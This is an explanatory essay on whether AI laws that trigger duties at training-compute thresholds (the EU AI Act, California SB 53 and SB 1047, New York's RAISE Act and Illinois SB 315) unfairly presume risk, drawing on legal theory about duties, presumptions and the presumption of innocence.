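# Whether presumptions of risk based on training scale are unfair to AI developers

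## What does the law require when a training run crosses a compute threshold?

Some laws sort AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers of models above a set amount, called a compute threshold, have duties that other developers do not, such as testing the model, publishing documents about it and reporting accidents. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets such a threshold, as do statutes enacted in California, New York and Illinois. The duties apply before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous or that its developer has been careless. Critics say this unfairly treats size as guilt. Whether they are right depends first on what the laws presume and require, which differs between Europe and the United States more than the similar thresholds suggest.

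### Training compute and FLOP

A large AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. A FLOP count measures the total amount of computation, and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

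Engineers can estimate the total before training begins. In the common type of language model, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Working out how to correct each parameter then costs about four more. Hence the rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

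Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second without pause, would reach that threshold in under twelve days and 10^26, the threshold in the American statutes, in under four months. Real clusters run well below their chips' top speed, so actual training takes longer. A compute threshold appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate the figure from its own plans, without studying how the finished model behaves.

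### The legal vocabulary

The dispute over fairness depends on the differences between duty, liability and culpability, which people often confuse. A duty is something the law requires a person to do, whether or not they have done wrong. Employers must keep payroll records, for example, and nobody takes this as an accusation. Liability means being legally answerable, usually by paying, for a harm or a breach. Under negligence, a person is liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they must pay even if they took all reasonable care. Culpability is both a moral and a legal notion, and means deserving blame for what one did, intended or carelessly failed to do.

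A rule can pick out the people it binds with a fixed trigger or a rebuttable presumption. A fixed trigger applies to everyone above a threshold, with no right to show that their own case is harmless, just as a speed limit binds an expert driver on an empty road. A rebuttable presumption treats one fact as true once someone has shown another, unless the affected party proves otherwise. For example, courts have long presumed that a person missing for seven years is dead, but evidence that the person is alive defeats the presumption.

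### The AI Act: from compute to capability

The EU threshold applies only to general-purpose AI models, roughly those that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Technical evaluation, using benchmarks and similar tools, can test for these capabilities directly. Article 51(2) also presumes that a model has them if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

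A model below the threshold is not necessarily exempt, since the Commission may also designate models on other criteria. The threshold therefore serves as evidence of what a model can do. The Act then links capability to systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial edition, defines as a large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities. This risk may stem from the model's reach in the European market or from reasonably foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. These criteria all concern the model and its possible effects, and the provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) is involved only as the party that must meet the resulting obligations.

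The provider must first notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 52* requires it to do so without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before the threshold is crossed, because a company that has budgeted for 2 × 10^25 FLOP knows well in advance that its model will cross it. If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model as presenting systemic risk once it finds out. The provider may also argue in its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, which makes the European presumption rebuttable.

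Four duties then come on top of those that apply to general-purpose models at large. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
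- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The duty to mitigate is the most open-ended of these, but how much it requires depends on the risks the assessment finds. The provider of a harmless model would have little to mitigate, although it would still have paid for the assessment. Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Act also contains a presumption in the developer's favour. Once a harmonised European standard exists, a provider that meets it is presumed to conform with its duties to the extent that the standard covers them.

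These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the power to fine followed a year later. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may do so only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act or obstructed the Commission in certain ways, such as by supplying misleading information or refusing access to the model. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Crossing the 10^25 threshold does not establish fault, so a provider that crosses it, notifies the Commission on time and does the required work owes no fine.

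In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendments to the Act, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments postponed many duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends on how people use a system, but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the day the amendments entered into force, still sets the threshold at 10^25 and marks no amendment to Article 51. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. It can do so by delegated act (secondary legislation under powers that the Act confers), without going back through the full legislative process. No delegated act had changed the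 figure by 27 July 2026.

### California, New York and Illinois: compute as the definition

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three state statutes use the same figure.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of these laws. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer,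 so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

California's compute threshold is a fixed trigger because the number is the legal definition, not evidence of risk. A company cannot escape it by proving that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, because the test does not consider them. The company could presumably show that it used less compute than the state alleges, but no provision lets it argue that the compute figure is misleading in its own case.

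The statute's requirements for smaller frontier developers are modest. When they release a model, they must publish a report with basic facts such as a contact mechanism, the release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain employees who report danger. They must also report a "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level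 help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, secure their model weights and decide on deployment. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. None of these duties sets a level of safety that a model must meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. Large developers in effect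 write their own rules, which the state can then enforce.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company above the compute threshold must therefore publish and report, but faces no civil penalty under the act if it doesn't. The committee's analysis shows that pressure from opponents had weakened the bill. An earlier version had a maximum penalty of $10 million, a revenue threshold of $100 million and independent audits from 2030, and even that was much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before.

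The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same compute threshold as California's law (10^26), the same revenue threshold ($500 million) and nearly the same duties. In addition to a compute threshold, the original bill required that the compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed that bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

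New York's act is somewhat stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement need only identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people, and the developer does not have to prove that anything is safe. Penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Because this exemption depends on who the developer is, a company with a harmless model does not qualify.

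Illinois followed with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Its thresholds match those of the other two states. Morrison Foerster's later alert, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Act as the first such state law to mandate independent third-party audits. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements take effect on 1 January 2028. From then, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

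None of the three statutes lets a developer contest coverage on the ground that its model is harmless, but they do provide for changing the definitions for everyone. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update them, though the legislature makes the decision. The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

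| Law and start date | Trigger | What is presumed | What must be done | Can the developer contest coverage? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties from 2 August 2025) | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | High-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk | Notify within two weeks; evaluate; mitigate risks; report incidents; secure the model | Yes, by arguing that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breach |
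| California SB 53 (1 January 2026) | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Nothing; the figure defines coverage | All: basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | No | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (1 January 2027) | Same as California | Nothing | Much as California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement | No | Large developers only: up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
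| Illinois SB 315 (1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028) | Same as California | Nothing | Much as New York. Large: also a yearly independent audit | No | Same amounts as New York, also for failing to obtain an audit |

### Coverage and fault

As of October 2026, only the European and Californian rules are in operation; the New York and Illinois statutes have yet to take effect. None of the four infers fault from compute, so the accusation that they treat size as guilt is wrong if taken literally. The compute figure determines who owes the duties, and a penalty requires a further event, such as a missing report, a false statement, or a breach of the company's own framework.

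Large developers may have to pay without being at fault in two situations. First, the American penalty clauses, unlike the European one, do not mention intention or negligence, so a large developer that misses a reporting deadline through an honest mistake appears to be exposed to a penalty. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are excused. Even so, the penalty is for missing the deadline, not for the developer's size. Second, New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers a fee to cover the expense of administering their acts. A company owes its share because of its size, even if it complies fully, and the fee carries no finding of wrongdoing.

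The state statutes also make no presumption about who is to blame when a model contributes to harm. New York's expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible. New York and Illinois rule out a private right of action for violations, so an injured person cannot sue under the act alone. All three states leave existing law in place, and a plaintiff who claims negligence must still prove a lack of reasonable care, whether or not the model's training crossed the compute threshold.

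## What exactly is said to be unfair?

The strongest fairness objection is roughly as follows. The state burdens a company and spares others because of how much compute the company used to train its model, although nobody has shown that the model can do serious harm or that the company was careless. The company must answer for what strangers might do with the model. It must also show that the model is safe, when ordinarily the state would have to show that it is dangerous. A competitor with an equally dangerous model may escape these burdens because it used less compute.

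This runs together five complaints, which need separate answers:

1. **Blame without fault:** the law burdens a developer that has done nothing wrong.
2. **Blame for misuse by others:** the developer must answer for what criminals or careless users do with its model.
3. **Judgment by category:** the law looks at the class a model falls into instead of at the model itself.
4. **Unequal treatment:** developers of equally dangerous models have different duties if their models fall on different sides of the line.
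5. **Reversed burden of proof:** the developer must prove safety, and the state need not prove danger.

One of these complaints can apply to a law when another doesn't. If every AI company had to prove its models safe, the burden of proof would be reversed, but there would be no threshold to complain about. A law with a fixed trigger judges by category but doesn't require anyone to prove anything.

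Critics made all five complaints against California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill's first version came closer to presuming hazard from compute than any later American statute, but legislators rewrote it several times under pressure from opponents.

### The first version of SB 1047

As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener on 7 February 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models". The main trigger was training compute of more than 10^26 operations in 2024, but the bill also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on the usual benchmarks.

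Before training a covered model, the developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or autonomous conduct that would be criminal in a human, or comparably severe harm. The harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

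A developer that could make the determination certified its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state agency called the Frontier Model Division, and escaped the main duties. A developer that could not make it had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- build the capacity to shut it down completely;
- write and follow a safety protocol;
- refrain from training at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

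After training, the developer had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it had to add further safeguards before release and certify its compliance every year.

This comes close to a rebuttable presumption. The bill treated a model above the compute line as possibly hazardous until its developer could rule that out. Two features softened the presumption. The developer made the determination itself, without waiting for the state's approval, and it could use a shortcut if its model would perform worse, on all the relevant benchmarks, than either a non-covered model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had a determination. But a company training the most capable model yet had no such comparison to rely on, so it would have had to rule out hazards before the model existed.

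Getting the determination wrong was also risky. An unreasonable determination gave no protection, and a determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored foreseeable risks, including any that the developer of a comparable model had already identified. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30 percent for later violations. A revision in March added some protection for honest mistakes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that revision, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer that made an error in good faith would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties.

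### The critics' case

The most careful statement of the complaint about blame without fault came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI development companies. Its *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, objected that the bill targeted AI technology "rather than penalizing bad conduct", although existing law already made it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. The firm also pointed out that even strict liability for defective products applies only to a company that sells or distributes the product, whereas SB 1047 would have bound a developer that never released anything. The comparison is inexact, because product liability concerns payment for harm, while most of what the bill required before release was precaution. Still, the letter correctly identified that imposing duties before release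 is unusual in the regulation of software.

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", and not with a developer who could not foresee or block every use. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, likewise objected that developers would have to "predict every possible use of their model", as quoted in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research group, compared a model to an electric motor, which one manufacturer may put in a blender and another in a guided bomb. He thought it absurd to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb.

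Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave this complaint a theoretical basis in their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that whether a model's output is harmful usually depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and with what other safeguards in place. The text of a phishing email, for example, may look just like an ordinary business message, and the harmful part is the website it links to, which isn't shown to the model. If that is right in general, nobody can make a "positive safety determination" by examining the model. The argument also weakens the case of critics who would prefer that the state test each model individually, since those tests would miss the context too. It is less convincing for the harms that SB 1047 was mostly about, because if a model supplies the missing expertise for a biological weapon or carries out a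 cyberattack itself, much of the danger lies in what the model can do.

Critics who objected to judging developers by category focused on the numerical threshold. The Chamber of Commerce said that the bill regulated "AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", and Andreessen Horowitz called the thresholds arbitrary and predicted that ordinary start-ups would soon cross them. The firm cited the American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" by how many operations per second they could perform. Those limits would now cover a smartphone. This is a fair warning about fixed numbers, but it is a stronger argument for revising thresholds than for abandoning them, and the bill did provide for revision.

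Several critics said the bill treated developers unequally because it burdened small firms too heavily. Fortune (2024) quoted Li as saying that it would harm smaller developers "already at a disadvantage to today's tech giants". Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies with "armies of lawyers" can absorb compliance costs more easily. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill favoured the largest existing models and the models that others built on them, and so would discourage newcomers from training their own. The governor later gave the clearest statement of a different complaint, that a threshold treats equally dangerous models differently.

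The Chamber of Commerce said the burden of proof created a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it until it had established that the model was safe. A group of Caltech researchers said the required confidence was "virtually impossible" to reach. Andreessen Horowitz said it knew of no software developer that had ever had to certify a product's risks to a government, under penalty of perjury, before the product went on sale.

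Some on the other side wanted the burden reversed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, quoted with approval the principles of TechEquity, an advocacy organisation, including that the "burden of proof must lie with developers, vendors, and deployers". So the disagreement was about who should bear the risk of not knowing, as well as what the bill required.

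### From excluding hazards to taking reasonable care

The first amendments changed the wording that had caused the most offence. The April text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the "positive safety determination" a "limited duty exemption" and replaced "require" with "authorize", so that a developer could decide whether to make the determination. These changes affected the tone more than the logic, since a developer that did not claim the exemption still had the full set of duties. A later amendment lowered the standard of proof by requiring the developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that there was no hazardous capability, rather than to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one.

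By June the trigger had also changed. The clause about similar performance was gone, and a new model was covered only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Brookings explains the cost condition as a protection for smaller companies, which would otherwise cross the compute threshold as computing became cheaper. Participants in the debate largely overlooked that, together, the two changes excluded models that matched the largest ones with less compute, which the February text could have covered. This strengthened the complaint about equally dangerous models.

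Later that month, the Assembly committee removed the limited duty exemption. It gave two reasons. The first was the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22, which the committee thought put developers in an impossible position. The second was that the bill assumed advanced models are "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to carry out risk assessments, however harmless the model might be.

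The Chamber's description was wrong in an important respect. A developer that could not make the determination before training could still go ahead with safeguards in place, unless an unreasonable risk remained, and could claim the exemption after testing the finished model. Yet the complaint helped to remove the exemption, which was the only way the developer of a harmless model could have avoided the main duties. The committee thus turned something close to a rebuttable presumption into a fixed trigger. This largely removed the reversed burden of proof, but it also meant judging models more by category. A legislature that wants a threshold will find it hard to satisfy both complaints, because letting a developer show that its own model is harmless puts the burden of proof on the developer.

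Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August, removing the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, according to Maria Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a safety protocol that would fulfil the developer's duty to "take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This shifted the focus from how confident one can be that a model is safe to how the developer behaves, which is the ordinary standard of negligence. Brookings expected the change to bring less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied the standard for hundreds of years.

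The final text also narrowed the harms a developer might have to answer for. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed. The *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, explained that developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. Courts could still order a developer to correct an unreasonable risk before that point. Some demanding requirements remained, including a yearly independent audit from 2026 and a ban on releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

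### The veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) presented the threshold as the central issue, asking whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He had three main objections. First, smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. Second, the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Third, it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

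The remark about basic functions is accurate about which models the bill covered but misleading about what it required of developers. The bill would have covered a large model that only helped people write letters, and its developer would have needed a protocol and an audit. But the protocol concerned mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, not how well the model wrote letters.

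Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and clear consequences for "bad actors". He did not object to making developers prove safety or to holding them responsible for misuse. His message was mostly about protecting the public and hardly at all about justice to developers. He opposed the same threshold as Li and Andreessen Horowitz, but for reasons that would lead to very different laws. They wanted small developers left alone, whereas if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, as he argued, the obvious way to treat developers equally is to regulate more of them.

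In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations". Zvi Mowshowitz's line-by-line reply, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected to the governor's suggestion that his other AI bills were the ones guided by accountability and transparency, when SB 1047 was itself mainly a transparency bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure but attached much lighter duties to it, so he could evidently accept a compute threshold on those terms, whatever he thought of one in principle.

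### Which complaints survive the replies

Defenders of SB 1047 replied that critics had misrepresented the bill, and Brookings identified four major errors. Developers did not have to prove that every possible use of a model was safe, because the text at the time required reasonable assurance, which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer could not go to prison for a wrong prediction, since perjury in California requires wilfully stating something one knows to be false. The "kill switch" requirement was not meant to apply to copies outside the developer's control. And the bill did not apply directly to small start-ups and academics. The Assembly committee's analysis had already made similar points, adding that the bill neither created a licensing regime nor banned models above a compute threshold.

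Most of this is convincing. Andreessen Horowitz warned that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would become subject to the law, but the bill defined a developer as someone who had trained or fine-tuned a model with a large amount of compute. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and these models had been trained from scratch. The critics were on firmer ground on some other points. The bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning in the summer text, and the final version added one of $10 million. Brookings conceded that the wording of the shutdown requirement was ambiguous until August. Andreessen Horowitz also observed that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models. The cost condition therefore separated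 small companies from large ones less neatly than the bill's supporters claimed, although a start-up may not spend everything it raises on one training run.

The complaint about misuse by others still partly applies to the final text, which covered harm that a model had "materially enabled" and kept the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. In June the Assembly committee had doubted whether a developer could guarantee safety over such a range, citing OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Brookings noted that determined people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. This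 could be evidence that misuse is beyond a developer's control, or that a developer who publishes the weights knows what will happen. The reasonable-care standard left a court to decide between these interpretations.

The complaints about judgment by category and unequal treatment were barely answered, because the replies were largely about what the bill required and included little on why compute should decide who must comply. The Assembly committee even conceded the factual basis of both complaints. It wrote that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that a model with a tenth of that compute might one day cause critical harm. Its answer was to let a regulator update the threshold. Updating can improve the threshold, but some models above it will still be harmless and some below it may be dangerous.

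These two complaints are about the threshold, while those about misuse and the burden of proof are about the duties it triggers. If California had kept the threshold of 10^26 but required only a registration form, nobody would have had to prove that a model was safe or answer for a stranger's crime, though a developer could still have complained about the threshold. If the state had instead required proof of safety for every model that did well on a dangerous-capabilities test, the threshold would have tracked danger more closely, but the objections to the duties would have been as strong as before. The complaint about blame without fault doesn't fit clearly into either group. In the final bill, a financial penalty required both a violation and harm, or an imminent risk of it, so the complaint fails if it is about punishment. But a careful developer still had to write protocols and pay auditors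 because of the size of its training run, and whether that amounts to blame depends on what a duty implies about the person who has it.

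## Does a duty triggered by scale blame the developer?

"Responsible" has several meanings, and the complaint about blame without fault gets much of its force from confusing them. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, distinguished four of them in the 1960s with the story of a sea captain. The captain is responsible for his passengers' safety because that is his job (role responsibility). If a storm sinks the ship, the storm is responsible for the loss in the sense of causing it (causal responsibility). A court may hold the captain responsible for the deaths and punish him or make him pay (liability responsibility). Doctors may testify that he was responsible for his actions, meaning that he could understand and control what he did (capacity responsibility).

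The captain has his role from the day he takes command, whether he is careful or drunk. A duty to test a large model and report accidents is a role in this sense. It gives the developer a task and leaves open whether the developer has caused any harm or would be to blame for it.

Although the captain applied for his job and nobody asked the developer, people acquire many roles without agreeing to the terms, as parents and motorists do. A developer that decides on a very large training run can also calculate in advance which duties will follow. There is a practical reason to give the developer the task as well, since it has the model before anyone else does and can test it before release, and that reason would be good even if every developer had a spotless record.

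A duty to evaluate models is not a punishment just because it costs the developer money. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, points out that a civil lawsuit can hurt a wrongdoer more than a criminal sentence would, but that only the punisher intends the suffering. The same test works for regulation. If evaluating models became free, a law requiring it would still serve its purpose, whereas a fine that cost the offender nothing would be useless, so the developer's expense is a side effect of the law. The expense may still be unfair, but that is a complaint about who should pay for safety, and a developer can make it without claiming to have been accused of anything.

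### Acting before the facts are known

The EU's AI Act does more than assign a task. It also presumes something about the model. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave an influential account of presumption in her 1983 paper "On Presumption". As Godden and Walton (2007) explain it in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, a presumption rule links two facts. Once someone establishes the first (P), people who have to act should proceed as if the second (Q) were true, unless they learn otherwise. In the AI Act, P is that training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Q is that the model has high-impact capabilities.

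The inference ends in "Q is presumed" rather than in Q itself. This conclusion is an instruction about how to proceed, and it can be sound even if Q turns out to be false. Ullmann-Margalit thought such rules belong where people lack the information for a proper judgment but must decide anyway. The rules bind only the people who must decide, and everyone else can suspend judgment. Only evidence about the facts can rebut the presumption, and a stronger presumption takes more evidence to rebut.

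In *Presumptions, Legal Argumentation, and Defeasibility*, Aguiló Regla (2023) draws a related distinction between "it is presumable", which people say when they infer a fact, and "it shall be presumed", which is the wording of a legal rule. The AI Act's presumption is of the legal kind. A regulator can apply it to a model while privately doubting that the model is exceptional.

The need to decide does not show which way to decide, so a presumption needs some further justification. Godden and Walton list epistemic, moral and procedural grounds. The epistemic ground would be that models above the threshold usually do have the capabilities in question. One of the moral grounds in Ullmann-Margalit's paper is that one kind of mistake may be worse than the other. A simple calculation shows how this works. Let p be the probability that a model above the threshold is dangerous, L the loss that testing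 would prevent if it is, and C the cost of testing. Testing is then worth its cost when

p × L > C

Suppose that testing a model costs $5 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if the model were dangerous. Testing is worth the cost if more than one in 200 models above the threshold is dangerous, so it can be reasonable to treat a model as dangerous when deciding whether to require testing, while believing that it almost certainly isn't. A weak sign of danger can justify requiring tests but not a ban, because forcing the developer to abandon a model worth $500 million would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeded one in two.

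Criminal trials rank mistakes in the opposite order from rules based on training scale. Most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, so courts presume innocence and require strong proof of guilt. It is therefore consistent to presume both that a company is innocent and that its model is powerful.

Some presumptions, however, do wrong the person they concern. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, gives the example of a friend who fails to turn up for coffee. One should probably presume that the friend forgot, not that they stayed away to humiliate the person waiting. Presuming the worst would be an insult even if the evidence were equally thin either way. The AI Act's presumption is about the model's abilities, which for most developers were the purpose of the training run. The objection would apply if the Act presumed instead that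 developers of large models were reckless or dishonest.

### How far the presumption of innocence reaches

Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights grants the presumption of innocence to anyone "charged with a criminal offence", so on its wording the protection starts with a charge. This limit has a rationale, since a conviction condemns a person publicly and allows the state to hurt them deliberately. Hart thought this was tolerable only if the person had been able to obey the law and had a fair opportunity to do so. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, he observed that advanced legal systems excuse people from punishment for serious crimes if, for instance, they were unconscious or mistaken about what they were doing. Punishment without such excuses takes people by surprise, and Gardner reads Hart's argument as a demand for fair warning, like the objection to secret or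 retroactive laws. A numerical threshold gives fair warning because a company can tell before it starts training whether the duty will apply.

Even criminal law allows some presumptions against the accused. The leading authority is the European Court of Human Rights' *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). In July 1979 Amosi Salabiaku went to Roissy airport, near Paris, to collect what he said was a parcel of food from Zaire. An airline official directed him to a padlocked trunk with no name on it, then, on police advice, suggested he leave it alone. He took it through the "nothing to declare" customs channel. Officers forced the lock and found 10 kg of cannabis under a false bottom. Two days later the airline reported that a parcel with his name on it had gone to Brussels by mistake. It contained manioc flour, palm oil, pimento and peanut butter.

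The Paris Court of Appeal acquitted Salabiaku of importing narcotics because he might have believed that the trunk was his, but it upheld his conviction for the customs offence of smuggling and a fine of 100,000 francs. The French Customs Code deemed anyone in possession of contraband liable, and the courts excused only those who could prove *force majeure*, an event they could neither foresee nor avert. Salabiaku complained that this was an "almost irrebuttable presumption of guilt".

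The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It accepted that states may, under certain conditions, penalise a bare fact without proof of intent or negligence, and that every legal system uses presumptions. In criminal law, however, states must keep presumptions "within reasonable limits which take into account the importance of what is at stake" and preserve the rights of the defence. The French courts had met this standard because they weighed the evidence instead of applying the presumption automatically. They had also found something close to intent, since Salabiaku had ignored a warning and could have checked the trunk. In *Selvanayagam v United Kingdom* (2002), the Court applied the same test and again found the presumption within reasonable limits.

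The judgment supports thresholds less than its outcome suggests. The French government had argued that the Customs Code presumed liability and not guilt, and called the distinction crucial. The judges replied that the French courts had themselves moved from a presumption of guilt to one of liability, which showed how relative the distinction was. A legislature therefore cannot avoid the presumption of innocence merely by writing "liability" instead of "guilt". The judges warned that if it could, it would be able to leave the presumption of innocence without substance.

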